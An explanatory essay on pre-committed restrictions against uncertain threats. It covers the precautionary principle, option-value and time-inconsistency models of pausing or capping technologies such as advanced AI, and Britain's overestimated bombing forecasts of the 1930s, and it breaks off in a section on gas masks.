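# Committing in advance to restrict a technology when the threat is uncertain

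## What it means to commit in advance against an uncertain threat

A pre-committed measure is a restriction or preparation that a government or company fixes in advance, by law, schedule or public promise, so that abandoning it later is difficult. Governments have used such measures against dangers that had not yet arrived and that experts still disputed. Britain planned food rationing in peacetime. Countries agreed on dates to stop producing chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and Germany wrote the closure of its nuclear power stations into law. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies now discuss restricting or slowing the most capable AI systems in a similar way.

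Officials deciding whether to restrict a technology in advance tend to face a forecast of grave harm, experts who disagree about it, and the possibility that conclusive proof will arrive only once the harm is under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The problem is much older than AI. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, explains why proof so often comes late when a substance acts on something as complicated as an ecosystem or a human body. The effects may show only after the substance has been in use for some time, when it may already be widespread. His examples are asbestos, benzene and lead in petrol.

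People disagree about how much evidence officials should demand before they restrict a technology. Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argues that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect some risks altogether, and that talk of "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. The engineer and blogger prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, argues instead that rules against speculative harms entrench assumptions, protect established firms and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks, so regulators should watch closely and intervene quickly. Both want regulators to learn more, but they differ on what to do in the meantime. Watching and reacting suits harms that appear early and stop when someone intervenes. Asbestos disease appears decades after exposure, so even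 a quick reaction to the first cases comes too late for everyone who has already breathed the dust.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false alarm is burdensome action taken against a threat that did not exist or was far smaller than forecast. A missed threat is a failure to act against a real danger. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, or false positives and false negatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates them with antivirus software, which can block a harmless program or let a malicious one through. A stricter setting blocks more malicious programs but also more harmless ones, unless the software gets better at telling them apart.

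Research scientists tend to guard against false positives, because a false claim, once accepted, can distort scientific knowledge for a long time. Persson accepts this rule for science but objects when officials adopt it without noticing that their job is different. He imagines a county with high unemployment that is considering stocking a lake with a fish popular among anglers. Researchers at a nearby university warn that similar introductions have turned invasive, but nobody can be sure what this fish would do in this lake without releasing it. Whether ruining the ecosystem or forgoing the tourist trade would be the worse mistake depends on what the people concerned value, and Persson thinks no general principle can settle it for them.

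He also believes that regulating too late has been much more common than regulating too fast. He bases this partly on a European Environment Agency report, *Late lessons from early warnings*, which, as its title suggests, was unlikely to include many false alarms.

Scoring past decisions this way requires care, because the absence of harm does not prove a false alarm, and a decision based on a false alarm can still have been reasonable. The threat may have been real but luck prevented the harm, or the measure may have worked. The philosopher Christian Munthe, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would judge a decision by whether it was defensible on the information available at the time.

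### Forecast, measure, trigger, exit rule

Four parts are enough to describe any case of this kind, as a hypothetical water company's drought plan shows. The forecast is that a dry summer may empty the reservoir by September. The measure is a ban on watering gardens. The trigger is the date, event or measurement that brings a measure into force, in this case the reservoir falling below 40 per cent. The exit rule is the date, evidence or procedure that ends or loosens a measure, in this case the reservoir rising back above 60 per cent. Until the trigger occurs, the ban is a standby measure, meaning that the company has prepared it but not activated it.

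Measures differ in which part matters most. A phase-out reduces an activity to zero on a schedule, usually one set by dates. A moratorium, or pause, stops an activity for a time and leaves open whether it will resume. Its exit rule is especially important, because without one a pause can become a ban without anyone having decided to impose it.

Regulators already use exit rules that depend on evidence. The University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* notes that, under the European Union's approach to precaution, authorities may review a measure when more scientific information becomes available. Similarly, toxicologists set an acceptable dose for people by taking the dose that proved acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that factor as a default that regulators should replace once they have the missing knowledge. The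 same article covers the economist Alan Randall, who also wants the measure itself to produce evidence about the threat and about whether the remedy works. The more likely a measure is to produce this evidence, the less proof he requires before starting it.

### Acting early, acting irreversibly, binding oneself

Arguments about precaution often fail to distinguish between acting early, acting irreversibly, and binding oneself to act later. A household beside a river could do each of these separately. If the family carries the furniture upstairs before a forecast storm, it acts early, and it can carry the furniture down again afterwards. If it fills the cellar with concrete, it acts irreversibly, whether it does so before or after a flood. If it signs a contract to have a builder raise the doorways next spring, and must pay a heavy penalty to withdraw, it binds itself to act later, even though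 nothing in the house has changed yet.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls acting early "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". People often act early to keep later choices open, but when they bind themselves they give up flexibility on purpose. Sunstein's examples are Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before the Sirens sang, and constitutions, by which societies accept firm rules in place of discretion. People bind themselves when they expect pressure from interest groups, short-sightedness or weakness of will. More generally, they do so when they face what economists call time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today will no longer look best to them when the time comes to carry it out.

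A government can favour early action but oppose binding itself, or favour binding itself without acting early. For example, a government that promises to close a power station in twenty years commits itself heavily but changes little this year.

### Irreversible harm and irrecoverable cost

The usual argument for acting before a threat is proven is that the harm may be irreversible. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions during a decade of further study are, for practical purposes, permanent. But prevention can also cause irreversible losses. A company that builds new plant to cut emissions cannot recoup the cost if the threat turns out to be small, and if the authorities delay a project for five years, that time is lost. Sunstein therefore writes of "irreversibilities", in the plural. Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner and irreversible losses from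 prevention are a reason to wait, so the decision depends on how likely and how large each loss is. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible spending to limit it, but that conclusion would not automatically apply to other threats.

Everything is "irreversible" in the trivial sense that time runs one way. An afternoon spent playing tennis, for example, can never be spent working. Sunstein distinguishes two senses that are more useful.

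One sense is lost flexibility. Sunstein takes the example of a redwood forest from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. If loggers clear the forest, nobody can choose wilderness later, but if they leave it standing, both options remain. While the costs and benefits of logging are still unclear, it is worth paying something to wait. That amount is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other sense is the loss of something unique. When a species dies out, most people do not think enough money could make up for the loss. They still make trade-offs, and nobody spends without limit on a species. But Sunstein argues that counting the loss as one more cost misdescribes it, because the thing lost has no real substitute.

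Persson discusses a case where the choice between senses of "irreversible" can matter a great deal. A dam will kill all the native trout in a river, but engineers can remove the dam later and restock the river with other trout. That would restore most of what people lost if they valued the river for food or fishing, but not if they valued the native trout. Persson adds that permanence alone is a poor reason for alarm, since crushing a boulder for gravel is permanent too. He reserves extra precaution for losses that meet all three conditions of being severe, irreversible and irreplaceable.

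A decision that is formally reversible can also become harder to reverse over time. In an American case about environmental reviews, which Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer observed that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built, so a review late in a project is unlikely to change it. The same reluctance could make it hard to lift a restriction once it has its own agency and budget, or to restrict a technology once millions of people use it.

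### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn these concerns into a rule. Its most widely accepted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out a structure that the philosopher Neil Manson found in both this wording and its many rivals. Every version has a damage condition (what kind of harm counts), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be that the activity causes the harm) and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, the remedy applies. In the Rio wording, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the evidence may fall short of full certainty by some unstated amount, and the remedy must be cost-effective.

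The Rio Declaration states a weak version of the precautionary principle. It removes one excuse for delay but requires no particular step. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions complies with it as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. The record suggests that even this weak rule changes the debate, because opponents of regulation have repeatedly used the lack of final proof as an argument for doing nothing. That history counts against Sunstein's view that such versions are trivial because everyone already accepts them.

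A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It dropped the requirement that damage be serious and declared that people should take precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, which Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* lists as a separate tenet. This is usually read as requiring the proponent to show safety up to some agreed threshold, not absolute safety. The most demanding version, which Sunstein criticized, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

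### Whether precaution forbids itself

Sunstein objects that nobody can obey that strongest version, because regulation carries possible risks too. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has dangers of its own, so the rule that demands the cut also prohibits it. Manson made a similar point about a version that requires action whenever catastrophe is merely possible. It has the same flaw as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. There might instead be a god who punishes belief adopted for that reason, and the precaution might likewise lead to catastrophe in the long run. Slowing AI research is a current example of a choice with grave possibilities on both sides. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether it would help prevent human extinction or delay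 large improvements in the lives of millions.

The reply is to specify when precaution applies and then test the remedy in the same way. Few defenders of precaution want it to apply to every conceivable risk, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel has turned this reply into a procedure, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The decision-maker first chooses a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm. The decision-maker then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence under which the rule does not also rule out its own remedy, and takes the cheapest remedy that passes.

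Another of Persson's examples illustrates the procedure, although he uses the example for a different purpose. A pesticide kills a parasite that causes widespread illness and death, but it also damages the ecosystem. A ban fails Steel's test, because the evidence that the parasite harms people is as good as the evidence against the pesticide. A stricter standard of evidence does not help here, but a different remedy might, such as spraying only in certain months or avoiding certain areas. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from the activity (as under a ban), making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair it. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, likewise insists that precaution applies to every option, including doing nothing.

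The reply rebuts the charge of self-defeat, but it leaves open the hardest choice, which is how much evidence should trigger the rule. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. A low standard of evidence lets almost any fear trigger the rule, including fears about the remedy, while a high one excludes the uncertain threats the rule was meant to address. Steel's procedure narrows the range of standards without settling on one, and the choice within that range depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed threat.

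Precaution is also hard to turn into a mechanical rule. The philosopher Martin Peterson examined a rule with two clauses: prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat options as equal when catastrophe is equally likely. Suppose that two plans each carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise lead to either prosperity or a mild recession, with prosperity likelier under the first. The second clause ranks the plans as equal, yet any sensible person would choose the first. Stewart proves that this conflict remains even when decision-makers cannot compare all the likelihoods or values involved, and also extends a second result of Peterson's, against a version of the rule without the second clause. Stewart proposes instead a way of deciding that includes both precaution and ordinary trade-offs.

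## When acting early pays, and when binding oneself helps

The evidence needed to justify a restriction depends partly on what people can learn while it lasts. In a hypothetical example, a government does not know whether a technology is safe. If it is safe, deploying it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it brings no benefit and causes an irreversible loss of 100. The government can allow deployment now, ban the technology permanently, or pause it for one period, learn whether it is safe and then decide.

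| Choice | If safe (probability 0.9) | If dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Ban for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, and the pause is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A cost-benefit test that compared only deploying now (8) with never deploying (0) would favor deploying now, even though the pause is the best choice.

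The pause is slightly better, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, deploying now would be worth 14 and the pause only 9.5. The two options are worth the same when the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Two experts who put the chance at 8 and 10 per cent should therefore recommend different policies, even though their estimates are close.

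### When a pause teaches nothing, or never ends

A real pause may reveal nothing. Suppose it reveals the truth only with probability q. If it doesn't, only one period of benefit remains, but the possible loss is the same. Deploying is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the government keeps the technology off the market and gets nothing. The pause is therefore worth 9q, which exceeds the 8 from deploying now only if q is greater than 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

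A pause may also outlast its purpose, because officials are often slow to lift restrictions they have imposed. Let s be the probability that the restriction stays in place even after good news. The pause is then worth 9q(1 − s). A pause that is certain to reveal the truth (q = 1) beats deploying now only if s is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If the probability of revealing the truth is 0.95, s must be below about 6 per cent.

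These requirements are strict because deploying now is already a fairly good bet. If the loss were 170 instead of 100, deploying now would be worth only 1, and a pause with a 1 in 9 chance of revealing the truth would match it. A longer-lived benefit, however, makes the requirement on s stricter. If the loss were 100 and the safe technology yielded 10 in each of ten periods, deploying now would be worth 80, and a one-period pause that revealed the truth would be worth 81. The pause would be a mistake if it had more than a 1 in 81 chance of becoming permanent.

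### Quasi-option value

This reasoning goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version of it and the French economist Claude Henry published another. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) recounts the standard illustration, a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. As with the redwood forest, waiting keeps both options open. An analyst who compares building now with never building leaves out the value of what people may learn in the meantime, and so favours the dam too much. The argument holds even if nobody dislikes risk.

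Economists call the missing item quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it exactly for a choice over two periods. It is the value of postponing to a decision-maker who expects to learn the truth before choosing again, minus the value of postponing to one who can choose again but expects no news. In the example, postponing is worth 9 with news and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 9. If the news arrives only with probability q, it is 9q.

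The chance to deploy later can be worth something even if no news arrives. Traeger calls this the simple option value. In the example it is 0, because deploying in the second period without news would bring an expected loss. The decision-maker should postpone if the two option values together exceed the net value of deploying now. Here they do, because the quasi-option value of 9 plus the simple option value of 0 is more than 8. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, the simple option value would be 4.5 and the quasi-option value 5. Their total of 9.5 would be less than the 14 from deploying now, so the decision-maker should not postpone.

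"Option value" is used for two different measures. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who work on business investment, use it for the amount by which the value of waiting exceeds that of the better alternative, acting now or never acting. In the example, that is 9 − 8 = 1. Traeger shows that the two measures lead to the same decision about waiting, but one publication could report an option value of 9 and another an option value of 1 for the same project.

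The choice also depends on how impatient the government is. Suppose the loss arrives in the second period, and the government values anything in that period at a fraction β of what it would be worth today. Deploying now is then worth 9 − β and pausing is worth 9β, so pausing is better only if β is above 0.9. A government with a lower β should deploy, even if it accepts every other number in the example.

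### Whether the prospect of learning favours caution

When people choose how much of something to use, the prospect of better science can lead them to use either more or less of it in the meantime. In the worked example, holding back is the right choice because the government is neutral towards risk and faces an all-or-nothing decision.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that consume a useful but possibly toxic good. Part of what they consume in the first period remains as a residue, and damage in the second period is proportional to the accumulated total. Both societies face the same risk, but only one will receive a report from researchers on the toxicity before the second period. The question is whether that society should consume less in the first period than the other.

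The prospect of the report has two opposing effects on consumption today. The report will let society consume more later if the good proves harmless and less if it proves harmful. Society can therefore expect to be better off later, which is a reason to consume more today. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect. But acting on the report also makes society's future more variable, because a striking result in either direction will change what society does. A prudent society prepares for this by consuming less today, which is the precautionary effect.

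The strength of each effect depends on how people value consumption in the second period. Let v be the utility they get from it. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and it governs the wealth effect. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly people save when their future becomes more uncertain, and it governs the precautionary effect. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of better information justifies consuming less now only if

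P ≥ 2A,

that is, only if absolute prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion.

The condition that prudence be at least twice risk aversion, P ≥ 2A, is demanding. In the most common family of utility functions, a single number γ, called relative risk aversion, describes people's attitude to risk. Risk aversion is then A = γ/c and prudence is P = (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion exactly when γ is below 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. When γ equals 1, better information makes no difference to consumption today. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning hardly affected the best policy in several early climate models, which used that value. Even P ≥ 2A is enough only in certain cases, for example when the risk is small or when the damage can take just two values. Outside those cases, one can usually construct some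 examples in which better information raises consumption today and others in which it lowers it.

Irreversibility strengthens the argument for caution if the condition already holds. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that society cannot remove the toxic residue faster than it decays naturally. In their numerical example with γ = 0.5, the prospect of a better report reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, and in the example a slightly better report can raise or lower consumption, depending on how good the report already was.

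Spending on prevention can also be irreversible, which favours waiting. Ha-Duong weighed this against irreversible climate damage in a simple model of climate policy. Policymakers first choose between cutting carbon dioxide emissions early and staying close to business as usual until 2020. In 2020 they choose whether to limit the atmospheric concentration to 450 or 550 parts per million. Climate damage is either low or, with a probability of 10 per cent, 7.8 times higher. Ha-Duong calculated the cost of early cuts for policymakers who plan as though they will learn nothing, and again for policymakers who will know the damage by 2020.

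In the central case, early cuts cost more than delay by 0.51 per cent of a year's gross world product without learning, but by only 0.26 per cent with it. The difference of 0.25 percentage points, about 50 billion dollars at the time, is the option value of cutting early. It was positive under six of the ten sets of assumptions tested. Under the other four, early cuts were cheaper than delay even without learning, and the prospect of learning reduced their advantage.

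In all ten cases, learning made the first decision matter less because policymakers could correct it later. It never changed which first decision was best, although Ha-Duong attributes this partly to giving policymakers only two options. This is a useful check on the worked example, where the pause and deployment differ by 1 out of 9 and the value of learning determines which is better.

### Time inconsistency

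None of this yet justifies a binding rule. The government in the example pauses without one, because 9 is more than 8, and lifts the pause when good news arrives. Guillouet and Martimort (2019), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, object to earlier economic defences of the precautionary principle on the same grounds, that a law requiring caution is unnecessary if decision-makers would choose caution anyway. A binding rule helps only if later decision-makers would otherwise do something that current decision-makers want to prevent.

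Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even to a well-meaning government whose aims never change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses floods to illustrate the problem. A government that wants to discourage building on a flood plain announces that it will pay no flood relief. If people believed the announcement, few would build there. But once houses are built and flooded, refusing relief would hurt the victims and could not undo the building, so the government pays. People foresee this and build anyway. The Nobel Prize committee (2004), which awarded Kydland and Prescott that year's prize, gives tax rates and monetary policy as other examples.

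The trouble arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later. The same could happen with a phase-out if manufacturers expect the government to give way. They would have little reason to develop a substitute, and without one, the government would have a good reason to give way.

Binding can also protect a policy from successors with different priorities. Suppose that a new government takes office in the second period of the worked example and counts only 80 of the loss of 100, perhaps because the rest falls on other countries. If the pause has revealed nothing, the new government values deployment at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 and goes ahead. Its predecessor, which counts the whole loss, values deployment at −1. If the pause has a 95 per cent chance of revealing whether the threat is real, the predecessor values the pause at 8.5 without a binding rule and 8.55 with one.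 A 1 per cent chance that the rule stays in force after good news would be enough to cancel this gain.

Binding is worth far more when the loss is larger and the research less reliable. Suppose the loss is 170, the new government still counts only 80 of it, and the pause has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth. Without a binding rule, the pause is worth 0.5, which is less than the 1 from deploying immediately. With a rule that allows deployment only after good news, the pause is worth 4.5. Even if the rule had a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck, the pause would be worth 2.25.

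A binding rule can specify in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed distinguishes this kind of rule from one that requires the same action in all circumstances. A ban that ends when the technology passes a stated test responds to evidence, unlike a fixed ban until 2035.

### A tipping point that nobody can see

Guillouet and Martimort examine whether a rigid restriction can solve time inconsistency. In their model, a decision-maker chooses at every moment how heavily to use a risky technology. Using it brings an immediate benefit but adds to a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe becomes permanently more likely.

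The best plan stays the best over time if the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is or would notice passing it, but not if they could pass it without noticing. A catastrophe would end all later benefits from the technology, so the more heavily the decision-maker plans to use it later, the more there is to lose from passing the tipping point in the meantime. That is a reason to promise to limit later use. But if the later date arrives without a catastrophe, the risks of the intervening years are over and this reason no longer applies, so the decision-maker uses the technology more heavily than planned.

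Guillouet and Martimort treat the precautionary principle as a way of enforcing the promise. They model it as a law that fixes the level of use for a set time. The law stops later decisions from undoing earlier ones, but it also stops them from responding to how the stock has grown and what that implies about the danger. They prove that when the restriction is brief, the harm from this lost flexibility always outweighs the benefit of commitment. They conclude that such a restriction, which they call "a bad solution to a true problem", is never optimal.

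Ten months later, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) reached a different conclusion in a revised version with a new subtitle, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*. They found that a temporary cap is worthwhile if the decision-maker is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on. In that case the danger seems remote, so without a cap the decision-maker uses the technology too heavily at the start.

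In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), a decision-maker achieves the best possible result by committing in advance to a rule that lets use vary with the size of the stock. Lawmakers may be unable to write such a rule, so *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) assumes that a constitution can impose only simple limits and that a succession of officials with mistaken beliefs makes all other decisions.

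The mistake is to ignore the evidence from survival. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that society has already passed the tipping point, and that beyond it catastrophes strike once every ten years on average. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower that chance to about 27 per cent. A newcomer who ignores those ten years still puts it at 50 per cent. In this model, the newcomer's pessimism leads to less caution, because further use beyond the tipping point adds no danger, and an official who thinks it is probably too late sees little reason to hold back.

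A brief cap at the start then helps, if the furthest possible tipping point is either quite near or quite far. If officials are too optimistic instead, the same mathematics can show that a minimum level of use is better. Guillouet and Martimort expect blunt caps to be most useful where officials change often and dispute the evidence, and less useful where an independent agency preserves what earlier officials learned.

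The finding that a restriction is "never optimal" thus applies to a rigid restriction on a decision-maker who would otherwise make good use of new information. It gives little reason to reject a rule that responds to evidence, or a rigid rule when the likely alternative is a series of forgetful officials.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So far the government has learned by waiting. But people can learn some facts about a technology only by using it. Ha-Duong cites Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann's point that the case for some development is stronger if only development can reveal its consequences.

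In the worked example, the government could allow a trial at one-tenth of full scale. Suppose the trial is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, and benefits and losses are proportional to scale. If the technology is safe, the trial yields 1 and full deployment then yields 10. If it is dangerous, the trial causes a loss of 10. The trial is therefore worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, which is more than the 8 from immediate full deployment and almost as much as a pause that is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe. If the pause had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing this, it would be worth 4.5, much less than the trial. However, a small trial is safe only if a small release does little harm. If any release could cause the full loss of 100, as an escaped pathogen might, the trial would be worth −0.1.

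*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm, such as an AI company, decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. The firm learns which it is by scaling up and as time passes, since some side effects take time to appear. The firm gains and loses when society does, but it may receive an outsized share of the gains or bear too little of the harm, so it is more willing to gamble. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm wants or what it has learned privately, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

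Koh and Sanguanmoo call this rule an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that path the ceiling and revises the ceiling as evidence arrives. The firm may do as it likes below the ceiling, without tax or penalty.

The proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee has two steps. First, the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, and in that case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that plan. Second, the cap guarantees that value. If the firm scales up as fast as the cap allows, it is following the plan. If it goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as a worrying test result or a wish to keep the option of stopping. Because the firm is more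 willing to gamble than society is, any reason strong enough to slow the firm is strong enough for society too, so the firm's caution cannot leave society worse off, on average, than the plan would.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then of the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one that is time-consistent. The regulator sets the ceiling in each period based on the current evidence, so it never has to keep a promise it has come to regret and does not need to bind itself. Some schemes that add taxes or rewards below the ceiling offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would eventually want to change them.

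The results still hold if slower scaling also gives people time to make the technology safer. In the worked example, a pause that reveals whether the technology is dangerous, and gives engineers a 50 per cent chance of fixing it if it is, is worth 9.5 instead of 9.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's conclusion that no commitment is needed assumes a regulator whose aims stay the same and who interprets new evidence correctly. This regulator faces no elections or lobbyists, and no successor who counts only part of the loss. Such problems are the main reasons for binding a government, so a real regulator may still need a binding rule. The result does show that uncertainty and learning alone are not enough to require one.

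The speed limit's guarantees also depend on other assumptions. The harm has to grow gradually with scale, which excludes technologies whose first use could be catastrophic. The firm must know at least as much as the regulator. The regulator must be able to observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly, which the model represents as an infinite penalty for exceeding it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say who should set the limit, where to set it, or how to monitor and enforce it. Unlike economists who calibrate models to AI, they also do not try to estimate how likely or how large the harms from AI are.

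The model also contains only one firm, so no rival can continue outside the cap. Suppose, in the worked example, that a foreign rival deploys the technology during the pause with probability r, and that if the technology is dangerous, the loss of 100 falls on everyone. A pause that is certain to reveal whether the technology is dangerous is then worth 9 − 10r to the country that pauses. Deploying now is still worth 8 if a second deployment would not add to the loss. The country therefore does better by deploying than by pausing alone when the chance that the rival deploys exceeds 10 per cent.

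## Britain prepares for bombing and rationing, 1935–1940

British officials in the 1930s could not pause the technology they feared most, long-range bombers, because the bombers belonged to Germany, so they could only prepare for an attack. Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through." By 1938 the government expected a war to open with massive air raids on London, perhaps before anyone had declared war. In *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of the official history of the war, Richard Titmuss (1950) traced the government's casualty forecast to a handful of raids in 1917 and 1918.

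### Fifty casualties per ton

The forecast multiplied the tons of bombs an enemy might drop by the number of casualties each ton would cause. The casualty rate came from sixteen night raids on London in which, by the Air Staff's count, 21 tons of bombs killed 270 people and injured 818, or about 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

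Titmuss showed that the sample was small and untidy. Two raids accounted for more than 40 per cent of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused another 28. The official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, not 21. Removing those 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage lowers the ratio to 38 casualties per ton. The ratio for the whole country throughout the First World War, including raids on less crowded places, was 16.

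Estimates of the tonnage of bombs that Britain might face kept rising. The worst German raid of the First World War dropped three tons on London. In 1924 planners allowed for 100 tons on the first day of a future war, 75 on the second and 50 a day after that. In 1937 the Air Staff calculated that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. It assumed that a third of this would fall on France, made deductions for bad weather, British defences and other losses, and arrived at 644 tons a day for Britain. It also thought that Germany might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

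That same year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated Britain's military planning, considered how much compensation the victims of bombing might need. It assumed 60 days of attack, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals imply 600 tons a day:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties, a third of them fatal.

The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a higher ratio of 72 casualties per ton of bombs, including 24 deaths, after reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* applies that death rate to 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day and 700 tons on each day after it. Over 60 days, that comes to 44,800 tons and nearly 1.1 million deaths.

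The forecast was uncertain, but few people in government could contest it. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's views on bombing, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier for casualties per ton had come from. Better evidence reached the Home Office around mid-1939. It showed that 730 tons of bombs had fallen on Barcelona over almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War, causing about 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners who needed this figure ever saw it.

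Experts outside government were just as alarmed. In 1938 a committee of eminent London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the war there had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. Fear of panic nevertheless shaped the plans, and the Commissioner of Police had asked for about 17,000 soldiers to help control crowds leaving London.

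### What the bombs did

Air raids caused no casualties in the first two months of the war. The Blitz, Germany's sustained bombing of British cities, began in September 1940 and lasted until May 1941.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | 44,652 in 1940 and 1941; 60,595 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1,200,000 in 60 days | About 237,000 in the whole war |
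| Tons of bombs | About 36,000 in 60 days (implied) | About 57,000 by December 1941 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 15 to 20 in large cities |

The death tolls come from Titmuss's appendix on casualties. An official table, *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, attributes 51,509 of the 60,595 deaths to ordinary bombing and almost all the rest to the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–5. The number of deaths forecast for two months was about ten times the toll for the whole war.

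The multiplier explains only part of the error. Titmuss estimated that a ton of high explosive killed four or five people in large British cities, while the forecast implied nearly seventeen. At that rate, 36,000 tons dropped on such cities in 60 days would have killed between 144,000 and 180,000 people, far fewer than the forecast 600,000 but more than twice the toll of the whole war. The rest of the error arose because the bombs fell over many months and many fell outside the big cities.

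The precautions may explain some of the difference. In the raids up to June 1944, children were less than half as likely as women under 65 to enter hospital with injuries, which Titmuss attributed to evacuation. But the ratio for Barcelona was about the same as the later ratio for London. Unless Barcelona's precautions were unusually good, this suggests that the British multiplier was too high from the start.

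The forecast of panic was also wrong. Psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when the bombing came, according to The Spectator's (1950) review of Titmuss's book.

The planners were too optimistic in one respect, because they underestimated how many houses each ton of explosive would wreck. The bombs drove about 35 people from their homes, at least temporarily, for every civilian they killed, and about 2,250,000 people had become homeless by June 1941. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms in April 1939, but before the war nobody authorised buying blankets for rest centres.

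### Gas masks and evacuation

The government first prepared for gas attacks, though Germany never dropped gas on Britain. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the Air Raid Precautions Department issued in 1935 and 1936 were about gas, and by January 1937 workers were assembling 150,000 masks a week. Titmuss records that the authorities hurriedly handed out 38 million masks during the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed imminent.

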